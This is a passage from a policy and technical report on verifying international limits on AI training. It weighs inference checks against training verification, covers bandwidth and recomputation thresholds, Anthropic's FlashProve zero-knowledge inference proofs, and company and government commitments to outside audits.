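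In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping capabilities work at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", or runaway AI-driven progress, by a year. They published quickly because they consider the situation urgent, and they are not very confident in any one detail.

### Whether to verify inference first

Some researchers would begin by verifying that monitored chips only run approved models. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for an international slowdown, takes this approach and leaves verified training for later, as Lui notes. The argument for this order has four main premises:

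1. Governments may want to stop large-scale training quickly without shutting down the AI services people use.
2. Equipment added to existing data centres can distinguish approved inference from training.
3. Developers cannot train nearly as well under the resulting restrictions, or in hidden facilities.
4. The delay lasts long enough for someone to build training verification.

On the first premise, David (in Somerville) (2026) points out in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that verification tools are not ready. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean closing data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Verification tools would allow the data centres to reopen, so even an imperfect inference check could be valuable. David writes as a non-expert.

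The second premise has good technical support, at least for ordinary training. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that a rack of servers answering text questions receives about 20 kilobytes per second, while the fast cables between racks carry about 400 gigabytes per second. At a limit of 100 kilobytes per second, sending one set of 16-bit gradients for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take 94 days.

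The third premise is much less certain, because reinforcement learning needs less communication than pre-training and consists largely of inference. The same analysis concludes that the inference checks prototyped so far would probably not slow training much. To be confident of a substantial slowdown with today's algorithms, verifiers would need to achieve at least one of the following:

- show that approved work accounts for more than 95 percent of the chips' computation or memory;
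- wipe the chips' memory every few minutes;
- recompute outputs accurately enough to leave less than 0.01 percent of the traffic available for hidden data.

Existing prototypes for recomputing outputs leave about 1 percent, which is a hundred times too much. No known demonstration had met any of the thresholds when the analysis first appeared. A later, more optimistic edit says the measures are feasible at short notice and predicts that developers will prototype some of them within months.

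The analysis estimates that the measures, if they work, could provide at least a year, unless powerful AI is rapidly finding new training methods. Governments might also need a year to install them, which would give researchers about two years to develop something better. But Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept for their zero-knowledge training proofs to take 36 months, so the fourth premise is doubtful if work on training verification starts only when an agreement begins.

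Lui warns against putting most effort into inference but does not call inference checks useless or recommend concentrating on training instead, so the warning is compatible with much of this argument. One premise of the case for developing both is that governments or companies may accept limits on training but refuse a complete stop. Another is that methods for verifying permitted training take long enough to develop that waiting to start would be harmful. If both are true, a system that checks only inference could be ready on time and still be unsuitable for the agreement the parties are willing to sign.

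Some evidence supports the first of these premises. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Lifland disagrees and wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. A leading company's opposition would make a full stop harder to negotiate, though one executive's view does not show what governments would accept.

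Several results could help settle the dispute. Independent teams could attack the inference checks to test whether they meet the thresholds, and measure how fast a model can learn under the same restrictions. A training pilot would show whether replay can handle reinforcement learning at an acceptable cost. Better estimates of hidden computing capacity would matter to both sides. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* puts the median error in past intelligence estimates of hidden military assets at about 15 percent, and says it is hard to rule out that a country has moved 5 percent of its chips to secret sites.

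Negotiators could provide the most useful evidence by saying whether they want a halt or a limit. Until they do, it seems safer to develop tools for verifying both training and inference. Much of the equipment, including network taps, secure replay sites and repeatable software, can serve either purpose. Verifying training also requires work such as developing recording formats and methods for checking weight updates, which a small team could test without delaying the inference tools.

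### Anthropic's FlashProve

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype zero-knowledge system for proving which model generated a response. It built the system with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. Anthropic says such proofs could help verify that companies comply with pacing rules.

The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports these results:

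| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Proving speed on one H100 | about 110 tokens per second |
| Computation compared with ordinary use of the model | about 72 times as much per GPU, or 94 times at the heaviest load |
| Size of a proof for 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check that proof | about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads |
| Time to commit to the weights | about 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |

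Proving every response would take an enormous amount of computation, but spot checks could take little. If a provider secretly uses another model for 1 percent of its responses, the verifier needs 459 random checks to have a 99 percent chance of catching this, the same number as with replay. If each request has 1,024 tokens, one H100 could produce all 459 proofs in about 1.2 hours, and checking them would take just over two hours. The provider would have to commit to its responses before the verifier chose which ones to check.

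Faulty software could undermine a sound protocol, so the FlashProve release also includes a slow reference verifier written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. This verifier accepts only statements covered by the team's proof of soundness, and it agreed with the faster everyday verifier on every test proof. The team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the working code all match, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

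Because the proof starts from finished weights, a company could secretly train a model in violation of an agreement, commit to its weights and then give a valid proof for every response. A list of approved models would prevent that model from passing as an approved one, but the proofs would not show what the chips did between responses. Verifiers would also need taps and compute accounting to check that activity.

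Extending the method to training would require committing to new weights at every step. At 39 minutes per commitment, a run of 1.2 million steps would need 780,000 hours of machine time for the commitments alone. Many machines could share that work, and sampling could reduce the number of proofs, but the problem of proving backpropagation exactly as a GPU performs it would remain unsolved.

### Research support and binding commitments

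Under a binding commitment to training verification, a company would have to keep suitable records and let an outsider test them, or a government would have to accept such tests of its own developers. Funding research doesn't create such a commitment. ARIA paid for a design when it commissioned the FlexHEG report, and the government-funded institute that hosts Lucid Computing's testbed is testing equipment without requiring any developer to use it.

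In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter about pacing. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary technical and governance tools, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The signatures did not commit the companies to anything.

In their agreement with the White House, companies have made a firmer promise to hire outside safety auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells AI assessments and could benefit from stricter rules for auditors. A promise to hire a safety auditor doesn't commit a company to training verification unless the contract gives the auditor the right to test training records.

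Private contracts may give outsiders a right to check how a model was trained, so it is hard to tell whether any company has already accepted such checks. A public commitment would be easier to recognise. Before its next large run, a developer could promise to publish hashes of its checkpoints and let a named outsider replay randomly chosen segments of the training. Governments could make a similar commitment by naming the facilities they would open, the claims an inspector could test there and what would happen after a failed check.
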